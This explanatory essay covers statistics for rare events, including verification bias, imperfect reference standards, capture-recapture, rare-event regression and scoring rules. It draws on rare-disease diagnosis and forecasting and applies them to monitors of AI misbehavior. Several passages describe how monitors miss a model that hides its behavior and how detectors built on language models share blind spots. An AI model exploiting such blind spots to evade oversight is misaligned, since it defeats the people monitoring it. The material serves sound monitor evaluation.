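Counting only the verified cases introduces partial verification bias, because patients who tested positive are heavily overrepresented among them. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through a hypothetical cancer screening program with 500 patients.

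| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The correction for missing biopsies assumes that patients without one had cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. Under this assumption, the scan detected 67 of 117 cancers, so sensitivity falls to 57%, while specificity rises from 58% to 91%. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this error, called verification bias, in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

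The correction is unstable when reviewers find few missed cases. If they had found two cancers among the 40 normal scans instead of five, corrected sensitivity would be 77%. It would be 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in published work. A study of 435 women reported that a test for human papillomavirus had a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single missed case would have reduced this to 70%. In a heart disease study with 32 missed cases, changing that number to 25 or 40 moved the sensitivity of 65% by only about three points.

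For a rare AI behavior, the correction can become almost meaningless. In the earlier example, a grader flags 10,090 of ten million conversations, 90 of them correctly, and misses ten real cases, so its true sensitivity is 90%. If reviewers check all the flagged conversations and 10,000 random unflagged ones, there is a 99% chance that the sample includes none of the missed cases, and the corrected sensitivity is then 100%. If the sample includes one, it counts as about 999 missed cases, and the estimate drops to 8%. Even a sample with no missed cases is compatible with about 3,000 of them among the unflagged conversations, which would mean a sensitivity of 3%.

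Reviewers can find more missed cases by sampling most heavily from conversations that the grader scored just below its threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This does little to find cases that the grader scored as entirely innocent, which may be the most dangerous ones if the model was hiding its behavior.

### When the reference standard is also unreliable

All these corrections assume that verification correctly shows whether a patient has the disease. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues reviewed 209 articles on evaluating tests when the reference standard is missing or imperfect. They found 51 statistical methods for cases where only some patients receive the standard, but clinical researchers had used few of them.

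An imperfect reference standard distorts a new test's apparent sensitivity especially badly when the disease is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people have a disease, and the standard has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It correctly identifies 90 people and wrongly labels 99 healthy ones as diseased. A perfect new test would flag only 90 of these 189 apparent cases, so its sensitivity would seem to be 48%.

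If researchers know the standard's false-alarm rate *f*, they can correct for it:

sensitivity = [share positive on both tests − *f* × share positive on the new test] / [share positive on the standard − *f*]

The formula returns 100% when *f* is set to its correct value of 1%, but it returns 64% when *f* is 0.5% and an impossible 227% when *f* is 1.5%. The standard's accuracy must therefore be known very precisely. The formula also assumes that, among people with the same true status, errors by the standard and the new test are independent. One of the seven correction methods that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found gives a range of possible values instead of a single figure.

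Researchers can also combine several imperfect tests into a composite standard, using a rule fixed in advance. Counting a patient as diseased if any test is positive finds more real cases but also includes the false positives from every test, which soon outnumber real cases when the disease is rare. Requiring all tests to be positive reduces false positives but misses more real cases. Researchers should leave the new test out of the composite, because otherwise they are partly comparing it with itself.

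When no rule defines the disease, a panel of experts can diagnose each patient. In the protocol for a study of *Bladder pain syndrome*, the panel does so without using the tests under evaluation, and the researchers measure how well the panelists agree. Agreement shows that the experts apply similar criteria, but they may also make the same mistakes.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that discrepancy analysis, which rechecks only the cases where the new test and the standard disagree, gives biased results and that methodologists generally advise against it. It never rechecks cases that both got wrong, so it tends to favor the new test. JMIR, a medical journal, reports an example from a trial of an AI model on children's genetic diseases. When the researchers reexamined the one case the model had apparently got wrong, they found that it had identified a second diagnosis that clinicians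 had missed. The discovery was useful, but to measure accuracy fairly, the researchers would also have needed to reexamine some of the apparent successes.

#### Latent class models

A latent class model treats every patient's true status as unknown. It uses the pattern of agreement among the tests to estimate the base rate and each test's accuracy at the same time.

Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of results. The shares of the eight patterns must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. If the tests' errors are independent, there are also seven unknowns: the base rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Researchers can then estimate all seven. Two tests provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns, so researchers need a second population or outside information about the tests.

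Allowing errors to be correlated adds more unknowns than three tests can determine, and researchers must decide what form the correlation takes. According to Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, studies have found that models with different assumptions about this correlation can all fit the same data well but give different sensitivities and specificities. A good fit therefore does not show which estimates are right. Li and Liu (2019), who evaluated two tuberculosis tests this way in *Comparison of Two Bayesian Methods*, also treat correlation as a problem that cannot be ignored. They could check their results against discharge diagnoses, but developers studying a behavior that lacks confident labels, such as AI deception, have nothing equivalent.

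Rarity makes the problem worse. Suppose a behavior occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations, but all three detectors wrongly flag the same 1 in 10,000, perhaps because they contain fiction about sabotage. These innocent conversations outnumber the real cases ten to one, so they will make up most of the group that the model identifies as "cases".

### Estimating how many cases everyone missed

Reviewers can compare two imperfect detectors by verifying only the cases that at least one of them flags. If they confirm 40 real cases from the first detector and 30 from the second, the first is a third more sensitive, no matter how many cases both missed.

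Capture-recapture estimates how many cases went undetected. Ecologists developed it to count animals by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite a version by Böhning and Patilea (2008) for two screening tests when only positive results are verified.

Suppose that the two detectors have 12 confirmed cases in common. The second caught 12 of the first one's 40 cases, or 30%. If the detectors err independently, the second also caught 30% of all cases, and since it caught 30, there must be 100:

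estimated total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the detectors found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 cases, so by this estimate both missed 42. The estimate is imprecise because the overlap is small. An overlap of 9 would have suggested 133 cases in total, and one of 15 would have suggested 80.

Dependence between the detectors can distort the estimate much more than chance does. Suppose there are 100 cases, but the detectors tend to catch the same ones, so both catch 24 instead of 12. The estimated total falls to 50. Together the detectors have found 46 cases, so a developer would conclude that four remain when 54 do. Detectors that specialize in different kinds of misbehavior make the estimate too high, because they rarely catch the same cases even if few remain to be found.

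The estimate also leaves out any case that neither detector can recognize. If there were 900 such cases, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 12, and the estimate would still be 100.

### What solved cases leave out

These problems affect current evaluations of AI systems that diagnose rare diseases. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, one of the best-known of these systems. Its language model converts a patient's record into standard terms for symptoms, searches the medical literature and earlier cases, drafts a list of possible diseases, and looks for further evidence before ranking them. The version published in *Nature* (2026) reports that DeepRare, when given only symptoms, ranked the correct disease first in an average of 57% of cases, 24 percentage points more than the next best method.

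The main evaluation of DeepRare used 6,401 cases from eight datasets, and the results depended heavily on where the cases came from. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 78% of 40 cases from research papers, but in only 29% of 1,875 cases from a Boston hospital. Zhao, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that published cases are often typical and well documented, and so relatively easy to diagnose.

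The researchers also compared DeepRare with five experienced physicians on hospital cases. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 64.4% of them, and the physicians averaged 54.6%. The comparison began with 200 cases, but the researchers dropped 37 that physicians considered too poorly documented. If DeepRare had failed on all 37, its score would have been about 53%. DeepRare and the physicians saw only a list of standardized symptoms, whereas a physician normally reads the full record and examines the patient.

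In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared DeepRare with their own model, RaDaR, on records from three hospitals. RaDaR, which read the full text, included the correct disease among its top five 21 to 35 percentage points more often than DeepRare. When RaDaR received only coded symptoms, its score at one hospital fell from 67% to 35%. The researchers were testing a competitor to their own model, but this drop supports their explanation that coding loses important details. An AI detector that reads a short summary of a transcript may lose evidence in the same way.

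Performance can fall even further on patients whom ordinary medicine has failed to diagnose. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, tested liteOdyssey, which gives a language model medical databases and a diagnostic procedure refined by clinicians. On 1,243 public cases, it ranked the correct disease first 59.3% of the time, against 26.5% for the language model alone. On 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American program for people still undiagnosed after earlier tests, the figures were 20.4% and 16.7%. liteOdyssey's advantage over the model alone therefore shrank from about 33 percentage points to about 4. The test on the network's patients used a slightly older language model, which may explain a little of the difference. All 515 patients had eventually received a diagnosis, so the test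 excluded patients whom nobody could diagnose.

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* describes such patients as difficult because their symptoms often affect several organs, their genetic results are hard to interpret, and their records contain findings unrelated to the final diagnosis. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin and Wu (2026) found that current models did poorly on 145 real hospital patients. But a model that scores low can still be useful. VUMC News' *AI tools could shorten ‘diagnostic odyssey’ for patients with rare diseases* (2025) reports that two language models diagnosed 13.3% and 10.0% of patients in the network, compared with 5.6% in earlier clinical review.

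Published cases may also be in a model's training data. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 19 sets of results and rated all at high risk of bias, 18 partly because test cases may have leaked into the training data. One specially trained model was right in 47.6% of cases when the disease had appeared in its training set, and in 7.0% when it had not. liteOdyssey's written procedure generalized better. Its advantage was just as large on 679 diseases that its developers had not used, although the underlying language model's training data may have included information about them.

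A study at Boston Children's Hospital shows how much unsolved cases can differ from solved ones. According to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), its model found the correct answer in both of two runs for 48 of 51 solved cases, and for 45 of 57 in another set. It then helped physicians reach 18 diagnoses in 376 unsolved cases, or 4.8%. Nobody knows how many of the 376 had a cause that the data could reveal, so the 4.8% is not a measure of sensitivity. Seven of the 18 diagnoses had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the researchers' records. The study did not measure how much work false leads caused.

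Most of these evaluations also include only people with a rare disease, so they measure something close to sensitivity and cannot show how often a system would suggest a rare disease to someone without one. Zhao, Wu and colleagues note that DeepRare is mainly for patients whose doctors already suspect a rare disease, and that it would need further development before being used for screening in non-specialist settings.

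The best evidence of practical benefit so far is a randomized trial by Chen and colleagues. Of 84 physicians, 76 completed the trial, each diagnosing five cases with either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR. Those with RaDaR were correct 21 percentage points more often. A developer could run a similar trial on whether a detector helps human reviewers find known cases of AI misbehavior, but it too would depend on cases that someone had already solved.

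### Detectors of AI misbehavior

Measuring specificity is the easier half of evaluating a medical test, and it carries over well to AI. Developers have abundant ordinary conversations, and when the target behavior is very rare, they can measure specificity without labeling those conversations. If a detector flags 1,000 of a million conversations, its false-alarm rate is at most about 0.1%, even if every alarm is false. This figure applies only to similar traffic, so a detector that rarely flags recipe requests may still raise many false alarms on security researchers' conversations.

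Sensitivity is much harder to measure. Known cases come from incidents that someone noticed, attacks that testers devised, and models deliberately trained to misbehave. Like severe cases in a hospital, these may be easier to detect than cases that arise in ordinary use. Incidents that an earlier detector found are especially misleading, because a new detector built on similar principles will probably find them too. Once a company publishes an incident, later language models may also recognize it from their training.

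Adding a second detector helps less than the capture-recapture formula suggests if both are language models. They may have learned from much of the same text, and developers sometimes train one model on another's outputs. They may also receive the same written definition of the behavior, with the same gaps. If an innocent-sounding explanation causes one to miss a case, the other is likely to miss it too. This produces the kind of large overlap that led the formula to estimate four missed cases when there were 54.

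Language models can favor their own outputs, so Nguyen, Gray and colleagues used models from different companies when they scored liteOdyssey. This sensible precaution removes the favoritism, but the different models may still have trouble with the same cases, as independently written programs often do.

Detectors that use different evidence are more likely to make different mistakes. For example, a language model might read the conversation, a separate program might check network logs for unauthorized connections, and users might submit complaints. Developers can test for shared blind spots by planting known cases and counting how often two detectors miss the same ones. If each misses 20% of planted cases and their errors are independent, both should miss about 4%. If both miss 15%, their errors are strongly correlated, and a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of cases will probably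 be too low.

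## Fitting and scoring predictions of events that rarely happen

A detector judges existing cases, and a forecaster estimates how likely a future event is. When the event is rare, both can appear accurate by almost always answering "no". Meteorologists learned this from the 1884 forecasts of J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the U.S. Army Signal Corps, who predicted whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) gives his results for March to May.

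| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley's forecasts were useful. They caught 28 of the 51 cases, and a tornado followed 28% of his warnings, against a base rate of 1.8%. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because most of the forecasts it counts are correct "no" answers. The AI grader in the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, is right 99.9% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

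Gilbert proposed a score that subtracts the hits a random guesser would get with the same number of warnings:

Gilbert's score = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits)

A hundred random warnings would have produced 1.8 hits, and correcting for those gives Finley a score of 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined a forecaster who is infallible some of the time and guesses at random otherwise. To match Finley's results, this forecaster would have to be infallible for a share of the time equal to sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.523. Always predicting "no tornado" scores zero on both measures.

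The two scores can differ greatly when events are very rare. The grader gets 0.90 on Peirce's score and 0.009 on Gilbert's, because its false alarms are a tiny share of all innocent conversations but far outnumber its hits. The diagnostic odds ratio can mislead too. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, from an Australian weather research center, calculates a ratio of about 45 and interprets it as the odds that a tornado forecast would be a hit. Those odds were 28 to 72. Publishing all four counts avoids such confusion, although the counts will be wrong wherever the labels are wrong. Finley acknowledged that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory, so some of his false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

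### Keeping every event and a few non-events

Political scientists who study the causes of war have the same imbalance in their data. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, assembled 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries since the Second World War. The pair was at war in only 1,042 of them, or 0.34%. Researchers who collect so many records can gather only crude information about each.

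King and Zeng recommend keeping every event and a random sample of non-events, usually no more than two to five non-events per event. In a simple comparison of two groups, the variance of an estimated effect is roughly proportional to 1/events + 1/non-events. With five non-events per event, the standard error is therefore only about 10% larger than with unlimited non-events. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) finds that discarding most non-events may cause no loss of precision, while oversampling the events can reduce it.

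AI developers can treat random conversations as non-events without labeling them, as they can when measuring specificity, and spend the money saved on carefully labeling the suspected cases.

The sampling makes events look far too common, and the model's probabilities need correcting. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, predicts the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*):

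ln(odds) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a known feature of the case, such as whether two countries share a border. Sampling by outcome leaves the slopes *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on correct on average in large samples, but makes the intercept *b*₀ too high. If *t* is the true base rate and *y* is the share of events in the sample, then

corrected intercept = *b*₀ − ln[((1 − *t*)/*t*) × (*y*/(1 − *y*))]

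Suppose a researcher keeps all 1,042 wars but only 5,210 of the peaceful records, or 1 in 58. The odds of war in the sample are then 58 times too high for every pair of countries, so the formula subtracts ln 58, about 4.1, from the intercept.

### What a score of 0.99 means

Developers often train classifiers on equal numbers of good and bad examples. Suppose such a classifier gives a conversation a score of 0.99, and the behavior's base rate is 1 in 100,000. In the training data, that score means odds of 99 to 1 that the conversation shows the behavior. In real use, conversations without the behavior outnumber those with it by 99,999 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds are 99 to 99,999, a probability of about 1 in 1,000.

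The same calculation works for any classifier whose scores are accurate probabilities on its training mixture. The score would have to be 0.99999 for a flagged conversation to have an even chance of being real. Small errors near the top of the scale therefore matter a great deal. At a score of 0.99, the actual probability is about 1 in 1,000, and at 0.999 it is about 1 in 100. A developer would need thousands of test examples to check that the classifier can tell these two levels apart.

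The correction lowers every score's odds by the same factor, so the conversations stay in the same order and detection does not improve. Reviewers who read the 100 highest-scoring conversations will read the same 100 either way, but they can use the corrected scores to estimate how many real cases to expect.

### What the correction cannot repair

The correction requires the true base rate, which historians can find for wars but AI developers often don't know for misbehavior. If the base rate could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, a score of 0.99 could correspond to a true probability anywhere from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The correction also assumes that the model has the right form. When the form is wrong, King and Zeng prefer to weight each event by *t*/*y* and each non-event by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *y*) while fitting the model. Weighting is more robust in large samples,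 but it makes the usual standard errors badly wrong, so researchers need a different formula for them.

Neither method helps if the events in the sample differ from real ones. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without the disease. The patients have also sought care and taken the right tests, so the model may learn the traits of people who do these things. Drawing both groups from people who had the same test, as in a nested case-control study, removes this bias, but the results are then valid only for people who seek such tests.

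A classifier of AI misbehavior may learn to recognize testers' style if its positive examples come from testers' attacks and its negative examples from ordinary chats. Adding innocent conversations written by the same testers would remove that clue, but would not make the staged misbehavior resemble the real kind. Suppose a real case looks so unlike the staged ones that it scores 0.01. Correcting for a base rate of 1 in 100,000 turns this score into a probability of about 1 in 10 million. The correction is valid for cases like those in the training set, but here it makes a dangerous conversation look even safer.

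### How few events are enough

Adding millions of non-events does little to make up for a shortage of events. *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2023) describes a theoretical result that the precision of the fitted model depends mainly on the number of events. With ten events, even the overall rate has a relative error of about 32%, and each additional feature adds more to estimate from the same few events.

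Standard logistic regression also tends to underestimate rare probabilities. In a simple case with one feature, King and Zeng's approximation implies that the intercept is too low by about 1/(2 × number of events). With five events, the odds would be about 10% too low, which is much less than the random error. The bias can matter more for the cases at highest risk. In simulated samples of 20,000 with about 30 events, the largest difference between the standard and corrected probabilities averaged 1.8 percentage points.

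Part of King and Zeng's correction allows for uncertainty in the fitted model. If the estimated log odds have a standard error of 1, it raises a predicted risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000, because the true risk could be farther above the estimate than below it.

With very few events, the model may have no solution. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) simulated a million records with two events and randomly resampled them 1,000 times. The standard method failed to find an estimate in 110 of the resamples. It also fails when some combination of features perfectly separates events from non-events, because the best-fitting slopes are then infinite. Firth's method still gives finite estimates in that case, but it cannot supply the missing information.

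Perfect separation is especially likely with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. A probe may use thousands of numbers per example, and when that exceeds the number of examples, it can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even with random labels. A perfect fit to 20 known cases is therefore no evidence that the probe works.

The minimum number of events needed depends on the model. With about ten, a developer can roughly estimate a rate and perhaps test one strong predictor chosen in advance. A classifier with many features needs far more, or must be trained mostly on other data. The developer must also set some cases aside for testing.

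### Rewarding accurate probabilities

A forecaster who gives probabilities needs a score that cannot be improved by misreporting them. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain that a scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. One proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the forecaster believes the probability is *q*, the expected penalty is

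*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The expected penalty is smallest when *p* = *q*. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the best forecast for any event with a probability below one half would be zero, so that rule would have the same fault as plain accuracy.

A proper scoring rule may still barely penalize poor forecasts of rare events. If an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000, always forecasting zero worsens the expected Brier score by only one ten-billionth compared with forecasting the true rate. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) notes that researchers in risk management and macroeconomics have repeatedly raised this concern. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, penalizes a forecast by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, so a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the event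 occurs.

Proper scoring rules cannot make up for a lack of events. Suppose one analyst puts the monthly risk of a serious AI incident at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000. Under the logarithmic score, each month without an incident favors the second analyst by 0.0009, and one incident favors the first by 2.3. A single incident outweighs about 2,560 months without one, or 213 years. Forecasters can build a track record sooner on more frequent events, but that record may not show how well they judge rare ones.

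### Judging forecasts only after disasters

People usually judge forecasts after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter in 2012, after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

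If people examine forecasts only when disaster strikes, the best strategy is to always predict disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, and they demonstrated it with simulated outcomes in which one-third of the variance was predictable and two-thirds was chance. One forecaster knew the predictable part, a second always gave the long-run average, and a third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 standard deviations.

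| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always gives the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. An extreme outcome usually requires some bad luck that even an ideal forecaster cannot foresee, so good forecasts look too mild afterward. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable.

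Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by sorting cases by forecast instead of outcome. For instance, they can take every occasion when a forecaster gave a 10% chance and check whether the event followed about a tenth of the time. For quantities such as rainfall, they can also use a threshold-weighted score, which assesses the forecast probabilities of exceeding various high levels on every occasion, including the uneventful ones. In the simulation, the extremist fell back to last place under such a score. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) reports that meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did, as measured by a score of this kind.

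The choice of score can also change whether AI or traditional weather models appear better at predicting extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang et al., 2026) tested three AI models and a physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model missed 47% of heat records, and 65% of the heat records it forecast did not occur. Aurora, one of the AI models, missed 73%, and 29% of those it forecast did not occur. The physics-based model generally did better when only the records that occurred were scored. The AI models generally did better at longer lead times on a score that also counted false alarms, but that score can penalize a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. Further analysis showed that the models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in how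 readily they predicted one.

Reviews of AI incidents can make the same mistake. If a developer asks only which detector would have caught last month's incident, a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score. A risk analyst who predicts catastrophe before every release would also look accurate by this standard. Test sets that contain only known misbehavior have the same bias. A fair comparison of detectors includes ordinary conversations and allows each detector the same number of alarms, because two equally informative detectors can look very different if one has a lower threshold.

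### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Some methods estimate a model's failure probability directly, without waiting for a failure. Researchers compare these methods on events whose probabilities they already know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu, uses small language models with one, two or four layers. The event is a particular token (a word or part of a word) becoming the model's top prediction for a random input. Earlier researchers had run the models on about 4.3 billion inputs of each of eight types to get reference values for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

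The usual penalties for a wrong estimate work badly at this scale. Let *q* be the true probability and *p* the estimate.

- Squared error, (*p* − *q*)², nearly ignores the rarest events. A tenfold overestimate costs 100 million times less at one in a billion than at 1 in 100,000.
- Squared error between logarithms treats a tenfold error alike at any scale, but it is infinite when the estimate is zero.
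- Itakura–Saito loss, *q*/*p* − ln(*q*/*p*) − 1, penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, and is also infinite at zero.

Zero estimates are common because a sampling method gives zero whenever the event is absent from its samples. Earlier researchers avoided the infinities these zeros cause by adjusting the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer would not have those probabilities in practice.

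Parulekar and Liu propose a different penalty, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss:

loss = *q*^(α−2) × ∫ from *q* to *p* of (*t* − *q*)(*t* + ε)^(−α) d*t*

The integral adds up the cost of moving from the true probability to the estimate, and each step costs more near zero. The small constant ε keeps the total finite when the estimate is zero. The factor in front makes a tenfold error cost about the same however rare the event is. The setting α determines how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. These are the costs with ε set to zero:

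| α | Cost of a tenfold underestimate | Cost of a tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 |

With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu suggest setting α to 1.5 for neutral comparisons, about 2 for monitoring products, and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks. With α = 1.5 and the ε they used for it, the loss for estimating zero for a one-in-a-billion event is about 30, ten times the loss for a tenfold error.

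The choice of α can reverse the ranking of methods. Parulekar and Liu compared their own sampling method, GA-AMLS, with QLD, a faster method that tends to overestimate. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and input type. At α = 2, QLD had the lower loss in all 24. GA-AMLS was usually closer to the truth, but some of its estimates were more than a thousand times too low, and the loss penalizes those severely at α = 2.

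The setting also affects what an uncertain analyst should report. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 1 in 1 million or 1 in 100 million. The estimate with the lowest expected loss is 1 in 10 million at α = 1.5, about 1 in 2 million at α = 2, and about 1 in 1 million at α = 3. Developers should therefore choose the setting before seeing results, and publish the range of plausible values along with the single estimate.

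The reference values are also uncertain. At a probability of one in a billion, each is based on only about four observed events and has a relative error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable values, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. For a dangerous behavior in a large model, developers usually have no reference value. They can use this loss to choose a method by testing it on behaviors common enough to count directly, but they then have to assume that the method works equally well on the rare one.

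## Artificial test cases: synthetic patients and models trained to misbehave

When real cases are missing, researchers can make artificial ones. Medical researchers generate synthetic patients, while AI researchers write scenarios meant to make a model misbehave or train a model to have a known fault. These cases are easy to produce and already labeled, because their makers choose what each one represents. But they are useful only if a detector's performance on them predicts its performance on real cases. Researchers can check this only for conditions common enough to supply some real cases, and must then assume that the result also holds for rarer ones.

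### Synthetic patients for a symptom checker

A symptom checker is an app that asks users about their symptoms and lists possible causes. An update that improves most of its diagnoses may make it worse at recognizing one rare disease, and the developers may not notice. In *Evaluating Rare Disease Diagnostic Performance in Symptom Checkers*, Nishibayashi, Kanazawa and Yamada (2025) tried to predict such changes with synthetic vignettes (short, artificial patient histories). All three work for Ubie, which makes the app they tested.

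They estimate that a developer needs more than 100 vignettes per disease to keep the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity below 0.1. This fits an interval of 10 percentage points on each side, since the formula for diagnostic studies then gives 96 cases when sensitivity is 50%. Physicians rarely write that many. One published collection has 400 vignettes for 254 diseases, with at most five for any disease. *Assessment of a Digital Symptom Checker Tool's Accuracy* used 24 for each of three conditions, and points out that vignettes for a single condition start to repeat once the typical combinations of symptoms run out.

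Nishibayashi and colleagues generated their vignettes automatically.

1. Look up the disease in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a public database in which experts record the signs of each disease and how often they occur. In Blau syndrome, for example, joint swelling is "very frequent" (80% to 99% of patients) and facial palsy is "occasional" (5% to 29%).
2. For each sign, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and give the imaginary patient the sign if the number is below its frequency.
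3. Translate the signs into symptoms that the app recognizes. Hyperthyroidism, for instance, becomes six symptoms, including palpitations and weight loss.
4. Draw the patient's age and sex from a distribution for that disease.
5. Run the app's interview on these patients with the old and new versions, and compare how often the correct disease is among the top eight suggestions.

The translation took about two hours per disease. The researchers generated 100 patients for each of eight diseases and added 16,715 reports from real users with other conditions. For each disease, they then compared the predicted change in sensitivity with the change calculated from more than 30 real users' reports.

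| Disease | Frequencies of signs in database? | Predicted change in sensitivity (percentage points) | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behçet's disease | Yes | 0.0 | +4.7 |
| Neuromyelitis optica | Yes | −20.2 | −39.7 |
| Scleroderma | Yes | +33.0 | +14.7 |
| Myasthenia gravis | Yes | −7.0 | −11.8 |
| Lupus | Yes | −25.8 | −37.3 |
| Multiple sclerosis | No | −6.0 | +19.1 |
| Crohn's disease | No | +31.9 | +1.7 |
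| Parkinson's disease | No | +56.1 | +46.1 |

For the five diseases whose sign frequencies were known, the predicted and actual changes had an R² of 0.83. R² measures how closely the points follow a straight line, with 1 being a perfect fit, so it can be high even when the predictions differ from the outcomes. These predictions were off by about 12 percentage points on average. For the other three diseases, the researchers assumed that every sign occurs in half of patients. The average error for those was about 22 points, and the predicted change for multiple sclerosis was in the wrong direction. Over all eight diseases, R² was 0.69.

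The comparison covers only five diseases, so the standard 95% interval for its R² of 0.83 runs from about 0.02 to 0.99. The actual changes are also uncertain because they come from few users. For example, the fall of 39.7 points for neuromyelitis optica has an interval from 9 to 71.

Predictions of positive predictive value were less useful. For lupus, the method predicted a fall of 24.5 points, but the actual fall was 2.9. Each rare disease made up about 0.5% of the simulated patients, far more than in reality, which exaggerated the predicted changes. R² was 0.78 for the five diseases with known frequencies and 0.16 for all eight.

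Nishibayashi and colleagues found 20 rare diseases that both the database and the app covered, but only these eight had enough user reports and a past update to check. For a disease with no user reports, a developer would have to assume that the method works as well as it did for lupus or scleroderma.

### When the test and the detector share the same knowledge

Generating more vignettes reduces random error, but it cannot correct an error in the database. Suppose an app recognizes a disease only in patients with swollen joints. The database lists swollen joints in 90% of patients, but the true figure is 60%. A test on 10,000 synthetic patients would put sensitivity at 90%, with a margin of error of only 0.6 points, when the true sensitivity is 60%.

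Even a large error can go unnoticed if the developers built the app from the same database. If the database omits an early symptom, the synthetic patients never have it and the app never needs to recognize it. A perfect score then shows only that the app reproduces the database. The same can happen when one language model writes the examples of misbehavior and a closely related model looks for them.

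Real patients also describe their symptoms differently than the database does. Ubie's method treats signs as independent, assumes that a sign always produces all its symptoms, and has the imaginary patient report every one, but real users may not notice jaundice, for example. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* warns that patients may enter complaints less reliably and more ambiguously than testers who copy them from a vignette, so vignette studies may overestimate accuracy.

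Test cases adapted from published case reports preserve real combinations of symptoms, but the patients they describe may not be representative either. Nishibayashi and colleagues avoided case reports because they often describe unusual patients, whereas DeepRare's developers thought published cases were often more typical than most.

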